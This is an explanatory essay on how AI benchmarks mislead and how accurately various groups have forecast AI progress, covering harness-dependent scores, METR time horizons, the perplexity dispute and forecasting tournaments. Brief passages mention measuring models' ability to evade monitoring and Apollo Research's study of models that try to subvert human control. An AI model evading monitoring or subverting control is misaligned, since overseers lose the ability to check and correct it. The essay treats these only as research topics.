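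Information about a test can leak into a model without anyone cheating. Bean and colleagues point out that developers who keep choosing whichever methods raise their score on a popular test will gradually fit their models to it, even if no model ever sees the questions. The makers of ARC-AGI, a series of puzzle benchmarks, keep some tasks secret, and *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) explains that they report the best scores only on private or semi-private sets. This protects against copied answers, but developers can still practise on similar puzzles.

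### Which humans?

ARC-AGI-3, the latest in the series, is a set of simple video games without instructions. The player has to explore, work out the goal and reach it in as few actions as possible. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, humans can solve 100% of the games. But in OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), Ilan Bigio and Ted Sanders estimate from the official records that the average human tester scored 48%.

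Both figures can be right. The 100% means that people collectively solved every game, and the 48% is for one typical person, whose score also drops for wasted actions. OpenAI had an interest in a lower human figure, but someone who read "humans 100%, AI 40%" would have thought the model was far behind an ordinary person, when their scores were close.

ARC Prize also had to choose a baseline for efficiency. It tested about 500 members of the public and, for each level, took the median number of actions among the players who completed it. This excludes people who gave up, so the baseline represents a typical successful player. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, used fewer actions than the baseline on 96% of levels.

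### One model, two scores

Astra reached that level of efficiency in only one of two test setups. The software around a model, called a harness, controls what the model can see and remember between moves. In ARC Prize's original harness, models lost their private reasoning after every move, and the oldest messages disappeared once the record passed 175,000 characters. Bigio and Sanders kept the reasoning and had the model summarise old messages. On the public games, the score of an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, rose from 13.3% to 38.3%.

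ARC Prize replied that a standard setup without company-specific settings keeps comparisons fair, The Decoder reports. ARC Prize now publishes results from two setups. GPT-6 Astra's best score was 62.7% on the standard one and 99.9% on the one adapted to OpenAI's features. OpenAI declared the AGI era based on the higher score, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% and 100%, respectively, according to ARC Prize figures that the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*.

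The setup can even change which model comes first. In *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, Mowshowitz reports that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79% on the standard setup, ahead of GPT-6.2 Astra. ARC Prize's results page lists Fable at 97.72% and GPT-6.2 at 100%, without stating the setup.

The adapted score is more relevant to a customer who will use OpenAI's own software. The standard score is better for comparing models under identical conditions, but those conditions can put some models at a disadvantage. For example, a harness that discards reasoning does more harm to a model trained to rely on it. Even 100% on either setup would not show that a model is an AGI, as ARC Prize emphasises, because the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of life.

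### Humanity's First Exam

Most published scores are averages over single attempts, which reveal little about whether a model would succeed every time. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026), a benchmark from Google, measures consistency with 544 easy questions, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in 136 families of four close variants, and each model answered every question six times. From these answers, Kelly and colleagues calculated the chance that a model would give 16 correct answers out of 16, four for each variant in a family.

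The five best models got 96% to 98% of single attempts right, but averaged 85.8% on a stricter measure of consistency, which requires 16 correct attempts in a row. Claude Opus 5.5 was 6.6 points behind GPT-6.2 Astra on single attempts and 29.4 points behind on consistency. Much of the drop between the two measures occurs because even a small error rate adds up over 16 attempts. Gemini 4 Neon was right 96.8% of the time, so if its errors had been spread randomly, it would have got 16 in a row only 59% of the time (0.968¹⁶ ≈ 0.59). It actually scored 85.8% because its errors were concentrated on a few questions, which helps a business that can identify those questions in advance.

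No person took the stricter test. Four people each answered one question per family, once, and were right 90.8% of the time, even after Kelly and colleagues had removed the questions that more than one of the four missed. If human errors were random, a person with that accuracy would answer 16 in a row correctly about 21% of the time. The true figure is probably much higher, because people's errors cluster too. The exam shows that models are less dependable than their single-attempt scores suggest, but it doesn't show whether people are more dependable.

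The benchmark also includes only questions that at least one earlier model had got wrong, so the scores overstate how often models fail at simple tasks in general. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers. People did worst on logical deduction, which the models almost always got right. Counting objects was among the easiest tasks for people and among the hardest for the models. Cognitive scientists would recognise this as a problem for anyone who gives models a test designed for people. A law exam doesn't test counting because examiners can assume that anyone who can follow the law can count, but they can't assume this of a model.

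Kelly and colleagues also report error bars, which are still rare. In the Oxford review, only 16% of the papers used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare models. For a score p on n independent items, the usual 95% margin is

1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

For Gemini 4 Neon, which scored 85.8% on 136 families, the margin of error is about 5.9 points, close to the 5.8 that Kelly and colleagues calculated by a different method. The right sample size for this measure is the number of families, since the variants in a family are too alike to count as separate evidence. GPT-6.2 Sol scored 86.9%, but with margins this wide, a 1.1-point lead is no reason to think it is more consistent than Neon. Because both models answered the same questions, a statistician would compare them question by question, which is more precise than checking whether two error bars overlap.

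### METR's time horizon

A percentage on one benchmark is hard to compare with a percentage on another. In March 2025 Thomas Kwa, Ben West and colleagues at METR proposed measuring AI by the length of the tasks it can do. They collected tasks, mostly in software, that ranged from a few seconds' work to many hours, and timed skilled people doing them. Then they had each AI model attempt the tasks and fitted a curve to its results:

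ln(p/(1 − p)) = b × log₂(h/t)

Here t is the time a person needs, p is the model's chance of success, and b measures how quickly that chance falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the right-hand side is 0 and p is 50%, so h is the model's 50% time horizon.

Suppose a model has a horizon of one hour and b is 0.6. Its chance of success on a two-hour task is about 35%. For an 80% chance, the left-hand side must be 1.39, so the hour must be halved 1.39/0.6 = 2.3 times, which gives a task of about 12 minutes. The model's horizon is therefore an hour if its user accepts a 50% success rate, but about 12 minutes if the user needs 80%. Neither figure is the time the model spends working, which is often much shorter.

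Critics object that METR's long tasks differ from its short ones in more than length. A short task may be a web search, while a long one may require expert knowledge of machine learning, so the horizon reflects knowledge as well as the ability to keep working through a long task. The timing also depends on who does the task. Kwa and colleagues found that the people they hired took 5 to 18 times as long as a project's regular maintainers to fix the same problems. The tasks are also tidier than most work. Epoch AI points out that the problems in RE-Bench, one of the task sets METR uses, give clear feedback and seldom require doing several things at once, unlike research on millions of lines of code.

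Some of these faults have little effect on the trend. If every human time were five times too long, every model's horizon would be five times too long, but the horizons would double just as quickly. A fault that grows with task length is more serious, because newer models get their scores from the longer tasks. So the rate of growth is more trustworthy than a statement such as "AI can now do a day's work", but this kind of fault can still distort it.

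### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch's index combines many benchmarks into one number by using item response theory, which exam boards use to compare students who sat different papers. Each model has an ability C, and each benchmark has a difficulty D and a slope a. The expected score is

1/(1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

A computer searches for the values that best reproduce all the known scores. If a benchmark has a difficulty of 140 and a slope of 0.1, a model with an ability of 130 should score about 27% on it, one at 140 should score 50%, and one at 150 about 73%. Models needn't all take the same tests. If one model took an easy test and a medium one, and another took the medium test and a hard one, their scores on the medium test help place all three tests on the same scale.

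Epoch's scores have no natural unit. Epoch fixed the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Its estimate for Gemini 3 Pro was 154, with a range from about 151.5 to 158.4, so a gap of two or three points between models may not reflect a real difference in capability.

Epoch AI found that the best score on its index began to grow almost twice as fast in April 2024, and that growth in METR's time horizon also sped up that year, by 40%. Convergent validity requires two measures to agree, but both of these rely heavily on programming, so they could agree because AI companies concentrated on it. "Twice as fast" also assumes that one point represents the same amount of ability at 150 as at 110, which the scale can't establish. Sceptics argue that benchmarks can only rank models. That seems too strong when the index is used to predict scores on other benchmarks, as it was built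 to do, but about right when it is used to predict usefulness.

A single number also summarizes a person's abilities better than a model's. People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. Models do too, but two models with the same score on the index can have different strengths, as Fable and Astra did.

### Percentage points and log-odds

METR and Epoch both use ln(p/(1 − p)), the logarithm of the odds of success. A score of 50% is 0 on this scale, 2% is −3.89 and 98% is 3.89. The scale gives a very different picture of progress from percentage points:

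| Rise in score | Percentage points | Change in log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| 2% to 4% | 2 | 0.71 |
| 10% to 12% | 2 | 0.20 |
| 10% to 20% | 10 | 0.81 |
| 96% to 98% | 2 | 0.71 |

A rise from 2% to 4% is therefore nearly as large as one from 10% to 20%, and more than three times as large as one from 10% to 12%. Todd (2026) says in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* that his early forecasts were too slow partly because he didn't appreciate this.

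Suppose a model's successors gain 0.75 in log-odds on a benchmark every six months, starting from a score of 2%. Their scores will be 4%, 8%, 16%, 29%, 46%, 65%, 80% and 89%. Someone who saw the first rise of two points and expected more of the same would predict 18% after four years. In the middle years they would think that progress had suddenly accelerated, and at the end that it was slowing to a halt, although the gain in log-odds never changed.

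The log-odds scale can mislead too. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test with four options, guessing earns 25%, and Understanding AI reports that about 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so scores can't legitimately go much above 93%. Someone who applied the formula without correcting for either limit would see a slowdown near the top caused by the test itself. Steady progress on this scale is also only an assumption, though it has fitted many benchmarks better than a straight line in percentage points.

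### The perplexity dispute

In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), argued in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that AI developers should compare models by perplexity, a measure that requires no test questions. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss, and can be read as the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing between when it predicts the next one. Pachocki published OpenAI's own figures for the logarithm of perplexity, which overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists as about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for a model that began to produce groundbreaking mathematics. If these are natural logarithms, perplexity fell only from about 2.7 for GPT-3.5 to 2.1 for the model that did the mathematics.

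Pachocki wanted companies to adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements. They would promise not to cross each limit until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thought loss was a good candidate for one of several such measures. He quotes a METR employee who considered limits based on loss much better than limits on computing power, because companies keep finding ways to get more from the same computers.

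Jared Kaplan, who led the 2020 work on scaling laws and is now Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He called loss an excellent research tool but saw three drawbacks in using it as a limit. Loss doesn't capture what a model learns from reinforcement learning after its first stage of training. Companies can change the measured loss by changing how they organise training or format the evaluation. A limit on loss would also push them towards more reinforcement learning, which could be more dangerous.

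oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) gives the figures behind the first objection, using *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*-style scores that Anthropic calculates itself. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had almost the same loss, about 0.904 and 0.902, but scored 127 and 149. GPT-4.5 had a clearly better loss of 0.876 and scored only 137. Three successive versions of Claude Sonnet had nearly identical losses and rose from 130 to 140. Since each company uses its own code to measure loss, outsiders can compare the slopes of the companies' curves but not their levels. Kaplan would combine measures of general capability, of the ability to evade monitoring, and of how much AI is speeding up AI research.

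Pachocki and Kaplan agree that no single number is enough, but disagree about what reinforcement learning does. Pachocki thinks that other methods mostly harness intelligence that comes from learning to predict text. On that view, loss measures a model's potential, and benchmark scores measure how much of that potential a company has used. Kaplan's comparisons show that the used part can grow enormously while the loss stays the same, which is a serious problem for a safety limit, but they don't show whether it can grow without end. One test would be to apply today's reinforcement learning to an old model such as GPT-4o and see whether it could do research mathematics. Only a company with both the old model and the new methods could run that experiment.

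## Whose forecasts of AI progress have been most accurate?

Benchmark scores may be doubtful measures of intelligence, but people can check forecasts of them on a known date. Since 2022, several organisations have asked researchers, practised forecasters and the public to predict benchmark scores, AI companies' revenue and mathematical breakthroughs. Enough of the forecast dates have passed to compare the groups' accuracy on these questions, but their forecasts of AGI can't be scored yet.

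### Kahneman and Klein's two conditions

In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein conclude that an expert's intuition deserves trust under two conditions. The environment must be regular enough to offer valid cues about what will happen, and the expert must have had the chance to learn those cues through long practice with quick, clear feedback. Kahneman had spent much of his career showing that professionals' intuitions were often wrong, while Klein had mostly studied people whose intuitions were often right, such as fire crew commanders. They set out to map their disagreement and found that they agreed on most points.

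Nurses in neonatal intensive care meet both conditions. Some could tell that a baby was developing a life-threatening infection before blood tests came back positive, although at first they could not explain how. Stock pickers fail the first condition, because if public information predicted a share's price, the price would already reflect it. Kahneman and Klein thought long-term political forecasting was just as hopeless, citing Philip Tetlock's study, in which political experts forecast no better than untrained newspaper readers.

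An expert's confidence is a poor guide to how accurate their forecasts are. As a young psychologist in the Israeli army, Kahneman assessed candidates for officer training and felt certain he could predict how each would perform. Results from the training school showed that his assessments were nearly worthless, but he felt just as certain about each new candidate.

AGI timelines clearly fail the second condition, because AGI has never arrived and so nobody has had practice at predicting it. The first condition is harder to judge. Computing power and training loss have followed fairly regular trends, which is more than political forecasters have, but no one knows which point on those trends corresponds to AGI. Predicting next year's benchmark scores is much closer to the nurses' work, since new results appear every few weeks.

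Kahneman and Klein call this mixture fractionated expertise and think it is the norm in most professions. Weather forecasters, for example, are better at predicting temperature than hail. An AI researcher could likewise be good at predicting the next model but have no skill at predicting developments decades away. Success at the first task may make the researcher overconfident about the second.

Some forecasters use explicit models instead of intuition, and this often helps. Kahneman and Klein cite a review of 136 studies, mostly in medicine and clinical psychology, in which simple formulas were more accurate than professional judgement in 63 studies, about as accurate in 65 and less accurate in 8. But those formulas were based on large numbers of similar past cases. There are no past cases of AGI, so anyone modelling AGI timelines has to guess some of the most important numbers.

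### Armstrong and Sotala's spreadsheet

Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI*, examined a database of 95 predictions and found that experts' dates for AI were indistinguishable from those of non-experts, and from those of past predictions that had already failed. Experts and non-experts both most often put AI 15 to 25 years in the future. We might expect this similarity if experts had no special insight into timelines.

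Armstrong and Sotala's comparison of experts with non-experts was a mistake. In *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, Grace (2016) noticed that their published spreadsheet had no column for whether a person was an expert. They had apparently used a column labelled "expert authority", which recorded how each person reached their prediction. An expert who gave detailed reasons therefore counted as a non-expert, while a layperson who relied on an expert's opinion counted as an expert. Five people, including Rodney Brooks and the futurist Ray Kurzweil, were in both groups. Sotala (2016), in a post with the same title, accepted the correction and pointed out that Grace could find the error only because he and Armstrong had made their data public.

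Armstrong then compared the predictions by the type of person who made them:

| Group | AI in 10–25 years | AI in more than 75 years |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |

The groups do seem to differ, although Armstrong warned that the data were very sparse. The difference isn't evidence of insight, because people who expect AGI soon are more likely to choose to work on it, and the futurists gave similar dates without necessarily having any technical training. Grace's correction removed the evidence for the original claim, but it didn't show that experts' dates are any better, because she did not have time to sort everyone properly into experts and non-experts.

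### Surveys of published researchers

AI Impacts avoided this sorting problem by surveying only researchers who had published at leading venues. But its 2023 survey leaves unclear which of the researchers' answers to treat as their forecast. The median date was 2047 for machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than people, and 2116 for machines that could do every occupation better and more cheaply. An occupation is made up of tasks, so taken literally, the second date should be no later than the first.

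Adamczewski (2024) explains in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that the dates also depended on whether researchers were asked for a year or a probability. Half named the year when the chance of a milestone would reach a given level, and the other half gave the chance that it would happen by a given year. The first group's median answer was that machines would have a 50% chance of being able to do every task in 20 years. The second group put the chance at only 30% within 20 years and 50% within 40 years.

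In Adamczewski's analysis, which combines the answers on tasks and occupations, the median expert gives full automation a 20% chance of being feasible by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103. The experts disagreed widely, with a quarter giving full automation by 2048 less than a 1% chance and another quarter giving it more than 60%.

Researchers have also changed their minds quickly. Sarma and colleagues note that between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, the median forecast moved 13 years earlier for tasks and 48 years earlier for occupations. OpenAI released ChatGPT between the two surveys, so the researchers had good reason to reconsider. But forecasters who use all the evidence should not be able to predict which way they will next revise their forecasts. If researchers keep moving their dates earlier, that suggests they have been too cautious.

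The researchers' record on nearer milestones is mixed. In 2016, 352 of them estimated when AI would reach 32 milestones. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* looked back at these estimates in 2023 and judged that the researchers had got the pace "just right" overall.

They did much worse on mathematics. In December 2024, more than 1,000 researchers estimated when AI would solve an open problem as hard as the Millennium Prize Problems, and Todd reports that their median answer was about 2054. Levent Alpöge and Claude solved one of those problems, the Riemann hypothesis, in November 2026, about 28 years earlier. A median of 2054 still leaves some probability for 2026, so one early success doesn't prove the forecast was unreasonable. But the error is very large for a forecast less than two years old, made by people who knew the technology well.

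### The 2022 tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament allows a more direct comparison. Between June and October 2022, shortly before ChatGPT appeared, 169 superforecasters and specialists made predictions about AI, climate change, nuclear weapons and pandemics. In *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, the Forecasting Research Institute scored the 38 of the tournament's 172 questions that had been settled by mid-2025.

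One question was about scores on MATH, the benchmark of mathematical problems. Experts had given a 21.4% probability to the result that AI achieved, and superforecasters had given it 9.3%. The Brier score is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't, so lower scores are better:

- Experts: (1 − 0.214)² ≈ 0.62
- Superforecasters: (1 − 0.093)² ≈ 0.82

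Someone who knew nothing and answered 50% to a yes-or-no question would score 0.25. The experts did better than the superforecasters, but both did badly. The same calculation shows a similar pattern for the tournament's other main AI results. MMLU is a multiple-choice test of knowledge, QuALITY tests the understanding of long texts, and the last row covers AI reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which it did in July 2025.

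| Result | Experts' probability | Superforecasters' probability | Experts' Brier score | Superforecasters' Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% | 0.62 | 0.82 |
| MMLU | 25% | 7.2% | 0.56 | 0.86 |
| QuALITY | 43.5% | 20.1% | 0.32 | 0.64 |
| Olympiad gold | 8.6% | 2.3% | 0.84 | 0.95 |

Over all 38 questions, however, the two groups were about equally accurate. The most and least accurate groups of participants were only 0.18 standard deviations apart, which could easily be due to chance. One reason for the small gap is that many questions were about unlikely events that did not happen. If one person gives such an event a 1% chance and another gives it 5%, their Brier scores are 0.0001 and 0.0025, so these questions hardly separate good forecasters from mediocre ones.

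Another reason is that experts also expected fast progress in climate technology, which didn't happen. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while the median forecast was $3.50 among experts and $4.50 among superforecasters. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, compared with forecasts of 0.60 million from experts and 0.32 million from superforecasters. The superforecasters expected less change than the experts in both fields, which made them less accurate about AI and more accurate about climate technology.

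Both groups easily beat a sample of educated members of the public. But the typical participant did not beat two simple rules, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, but the median was still no better than extending the trend.

### The AI Digest survey for 2025

A group with much more interest in AI forecast benchmark results more accurately. According to AI Digest's *AI 2025 Forecasts* (2025), 421 people answered its survey between 30 November 2024 and 20 January 2025. Epoch AI describes them as mostly junior. AI Digest recruited most of them through its newsletter and posts on X, and half of them expected machines to outperform human workers at every task by 2030. The table compares their median forecasts for the end of 2025 with what happened.

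| Measure | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software faults) | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |

The FrontierMath forecast of 40% was accurate partly because of the survey's timing. OpenAI announced its o3 model while the survey was still open, and o3 scored 24%, when the previous best was 2%. *How 2025 AI forecasts fared so far* notes that this score already exceeded the median end-of-2025 forecast from people who answered before the announcement. The 40% figure depended on people who answered later and could take o3 into account.

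The revenue forecast was too low, even though the respondents were unusually optimistic about AI. Many of them expected revenue to double or triple in a year, but it grew about 4.8 times. The survey had given them an outdated starting figure of $4.7 billion, but tripling the correct figure of about $6.4 billion would still have given only $19.2 billion. They also overestimated how many Americans would name technology as the country's most important problem, forecasting 2% when the actual figure was about 0.6%.

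People who expected human-level AI by 2030 were slightly less accurate about 2025 than people who expected it later, but the difference was small enough to be due to chance.

### LEAP's misses

The Forecasting Research Institute gives its panel, LEAP, a new set of questions about once a month. LEAP (2025) covers the August and September 2025 wave, which included 277 experts, 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public. The experts were 63 computer scientists, 57 people from industry, 60 economists and 97 researchers from policy think tanks, so many of them were experts on AI's effects.

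Todd, who writes about AI and sits on the panel, has compared some of the panel's forecasts with what happened. He predicted that the best FrontierMath score would be 32% at the end of 2026, which was higher than most panelists expected. The actual best score was 40% at the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. For LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of competitive programming, he predicted 23% by the end of 2026, well above the average forecast in each of the three groups. Models reached 53% a year before that date.

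The panel also underestimated revenue growth. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have combined annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but the companies had reached $100 billion by July. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040. Todd had put the chance of this happening by the end of 2027 at only 7%, which gives him a Brier score of about 0.86.

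In April and May 2026, the panel forecast METR's time horizon. At the start of the survey, the best horizon at 80% success was 1.5 hours. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that experts expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year, superforecasters 3.5 and the public 3 hours. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3 hours 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

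Growth from 1.5 to 3.5 hours in a little over eight months means doubling about every seven months. That is close to the long-run rate METR reported in 2025, but growth had sped up since 2024. Todd expected about 6 hours, which means doubling roughly every four months from the same starting point. Much of the disagreement was therefore about which past trend to extend, and the newer one proved more accurate. Todd says his earlier forecasts were too low partly because he had often put them halfway between the two trends.

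Superforecasters have changed their views more than experts have. Among panelists who answered in both summer 2025 and spring 2026, experts' average estimate of AI's impact by 2040 rose 0.20 levels on the panel's scale of technologies, and superforecasters' rose 0.39. Superforecasters now expect that in 2028 AI will complete eight-hour software tasks with an 80% success rate, two years sooner than experts expect. Superforecasters started out too cautious about AI, and their habit of revising forecasts may be the most useful thing they bring to the subject.

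### AI 2027 and the company leaders

AI 2027 is a detailed scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and colleagues published in April 2025. In it, AI takes over AI research and progress becomes explosive in 2027. Many readers thought it was far too fast. By 2026 its authors judged that events had moved at 70 to 90% of the scenario's pace, and Todd considers it one of the most accurate forecasts of the period. At 80% of the pace, events would be only three months behind after 15 months. The scenario's revenue forecast was too low. It put the largest AI company's annualized revenue at $38 billion in September 2026, when Anthropic's was about $65 billion.

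The scenario described the course of events its authors thought most likely, which can differ from their median forecast. A journey that usually takes 30 minutes may have a median of 35, because delays can be long but nobody can arrive much early. The authors' median dates for the scenario's main events were also later, so the scenario should not count as a claim that those events had an even chance of happening by 2027.

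In November, the group that wrote the scenario reported that AI's contribution to research was ahead of it. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) starts from METR's estimate that Anthropic is making progress about twice as fast as it used to, with perhaps 80% of the acceleration due to AI. From this, the group calculates that AI alone has made progress 1.7 times as fast, a level the scenario did not reach until five months later. Less than three months before the report, the group's own forecasting model had put the chance of this at less than 4%, even with Kokotajlo's settings, which were the most aggressive.

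Kokotajlo and his co-authors now expect that in 2027 AI will become good enough to replace all of a company's human researchers, unless developers deliberately slow down. This is a big change, since Kokotajlo had recently put the chance of it happening before 2029 at 50%. The change also depends heavily on one estimate of a speed-up. METR would not be surprised if the true speed-up were anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times, and at the low end there would be little speed-up to explain. The group is also judging its own forecasts, although it published the failure of its model along with the success of its scenario.

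Company leaders have made even bolder forecasts. Gizmodo's *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight. The Average Expert Disagrees* quotes Dario Amodei's early 2025 prediction that AI would be broadly better than almost all people at almost everything "by 2026 or 2027". It also reports that in late 2024 Elon Musk expected AI to be more intelligent than any single human by the end of 2025. Musk was wrong, at least if intelligence includes everything Hassabis means by AGI, while the deadline for Amodei's prediction is still a year away.

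In his October 2026 comparison, Todd concludes that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress over the past 18 months the most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. He suggests that when leaders said something would happen in six months, people should have expected it in six to 18. The same rule would stretch Hassabis's forecast of two to three years to a range of two to nine. But Todd derived the rule from short forecasts, and nothing shows that it works for long ones.

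Todd's ranking fits the tournament and LEAP, where experts were also more accurate than superforecasters on most AI benchmarks. His placement of company leaders is less certain, because they make many loose remarks in interviews, often without a probability or a clear definition, and their rank depends on which remarks someone chooses to score. LEAP's panelists all answered the same precise questions, which makes their mistakes much easier to find.

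### Few questions, one kind of surprise

These comparisons are not independent of one another. In the tournament, the experts gave the MATH result 2.3 times the probability that the superforecasters gave it. The ratios for MMLU, QuALITY and the Olympiad were about 3.5, 2.2 and 3.7. Better language models were behind all four results, so anyone who underestimated those models was likely to miss every one. The evidence is therefore closer to a single ratio of between two and four than to the odds of about 65 to 1 in favour of the experts' view of AI that multiplying the ratios would give if the results were independent.

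Nearly all the big surprises about AI's abilities since 2022 have also been in the direction of faster progress, so ranking forecasters by accuracy is almost the same as ranking them by optimism. The opposite happened in the decade after 1957, when Herbert Simon's predicted dates passed one after another and someone who always said "not yet" would have beaten him every time. A few more years of results would help only if some of them were slow, because forecasters who can tell fast periods from slow ones would then stand out from those who always predict the same pace.

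Forecasts of slower change have been accurate on some questions, even in this period. Todd notes that most forecasters, including him, expected little effect on economic output and employment by now, and they were right. Someone who judged forecasters only on those questions might conclude that the cautious ones understood AI best.

AI Digest's respondents also selected themselves to some extent, since they follow AI news closely enough to find a forecasting survey, and the institute chose LEAP's experts partly for their standing. Neither group's results show how well a typical machine-learning researcher forecasts. The surveys of published researchers come closer to showing this, but most of the people AI Impacts contacted did not reply. Famous successes are an even more biased sample. Todd mentions that in July 2025 Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, was one of the few people to predict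 the progress in mathematics, a forecast that the AI critic Gary Marcus called "pure fantasy". Schmidt deserves credit, but thousands of people make predictions about AI, and some would have been right by luck.

### What LEAP's panelists were asked

Forecasters' beliefs can be misreported even when a survey is well run. The first wave of LEAP described slow, moderate and rapid scenarios for AI by the end of 2030. Panelists predicted what percentage of the panel would eventually choose each one as the best match for what had happened. The institute first reported the average expert's answer for the rapid scenario, 23%, as the probability that it would occur.

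Critics pointed out that a share of votes is not a probability. A panelist could expect 23% of colleagues to choose "rapid" and still be certain that most would choose something else. The institute accepted this criticism in December 2025 and changed its report to describe 23% as the share of panelists that the average expert expects to choose the rapid scenario.

Another complaint was that even the slow scenario included a lot of progress. In it, AI could do about half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person eight hours, and robots could make coffee in some homes. Panelists who expected less had no separate option. One of the report's authors replied that these panelists could still choose "slow" as the best match, and that some panelists thought the slow scenario had already come true. That reply is fair, but choosing the best match lets people with very different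 expectations give the same answer.

The panel's AGI question, from spring 2026, avoids the first problem because panelists answer it with a probability. But the Forecasting Research Institute's median dates, 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters, assume that most panelists will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. The median expert gives that an 80% chance, so an expert with the median answers would give AGI only a 40% chance by 2050 (0.8 × 0.5).

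That expert gives AGI an even chance overall by the year when the conditional probability reaches 0.5/0.8, or 62.5%. The experts' conditional forecast is 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065, so a straight line between those points reaches 62.5% in about 2057. This is approximate, since the median answers to different questions may come from different people. But a headline that experts expect AGI by 2050 makes them sound about seven years more optimistic than they are.

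### From next year's scores to AGI

LEAP's panelists have often underestimated AI progress, which is some reason to move their AGI dates earlier. If they expected FrontierMath scores to rise slowly because they thought AI reasoning would improve slowly, the same belief probably affects their AGI dates, and they should change both.

But a person's forecast of when AGI will arrive also depends on beliefs that benchmarks don't test. Epoch AI gives the example of Lifland, who expected AGI in about 2031, and Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the company Mechanize, who has argued that it is several decades away. They disagree more about whether rising benchmark scores mean that AGI is getting close than about how fast the scores will rise. Both could have predicted every score in 2025 perfectly and still disagreed about when AGI will arrive. That may be why people with short and long timelines did about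 equally well in the AI Digest survey.

The 2022 tournament's organisers hoped that accuracy on short-run questions would show whose long-run forecasts to trust. So far, they have found almost no correlation between participants' short-run accuracy and their views on the risk of human catastrophe by 2100. This result concerns risks rather than AGI dates, and participants' accuracy varied too little for a weak correlation to be easy to detect. Still, it doesn't support the idea that the best short-run forecasters share a particular view of the long run.

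In a forecasting tournament, experts gave a 9% chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom will say by 2030 that AGI exists, while superforecasters gave 1%. The result will help a little in comparing the two groups' accuracy. If Bostrom does not say so, their Brier scores will be 0.0081 and 0.0001, which is almost no difference. If he does, the scores will be 0.83 and 0.98, and both groups will have been badly wrong. Forecasters would learn more from questions that people strongly disagree about and that will be settled within a year or two, such as whether AI can run a research project without human help.

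AI systems may soon be the best forecasters of AI progress. Alexander (2026) says in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that specialised AI systems now equal or beat the best people at traditional forecasting questions, and that general models such as ChatGPT and Claude are about six months behind. He thinks the next task is to find out how quickly this skill declines on other kinds of question. AI systems can practise on thousands of past elections, prices and wars, but like people, they have no past cases of AGI to learn from.

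## How much do inside access and independence matter?

Most of the forecasters who underestimated AI relied on published results, and AI companies publish late. They use new models internally before customers can, and they never release some of them. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026; RSI is recursive self-improvement, or AI building better AI), the forecaster Peter Wildeford warns that these internal models are stronger than the public ones. He adds that companies run their AI with roughly 10,000 times the computing power ordinary users have.

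Even a very skilled outsider can therefore be wrong because they lack data. Mowshowitz notes that someone who looks only at released models can argue that progress jumped once, when Anthropic's Mythos model appeared, and otherwise kept its old pace. The scores of unreleased models make that argument much harder to defend. Testing a finished model shortly before its release doesn't solve the problem. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests miss risks that arise during training and internal use. Apollo studies whether models try to subvert human control, but the same difficulty applies to judging claims about progress. A tester can measure what a finished model does, but not how quickly the company built it or how much of the work AI did.

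The people who know these things work for the companies. Many own shares, and their reputations depend on the products. In the autumn of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI began to let in outside evaluators, who can see some of the same evidence but own no shares.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

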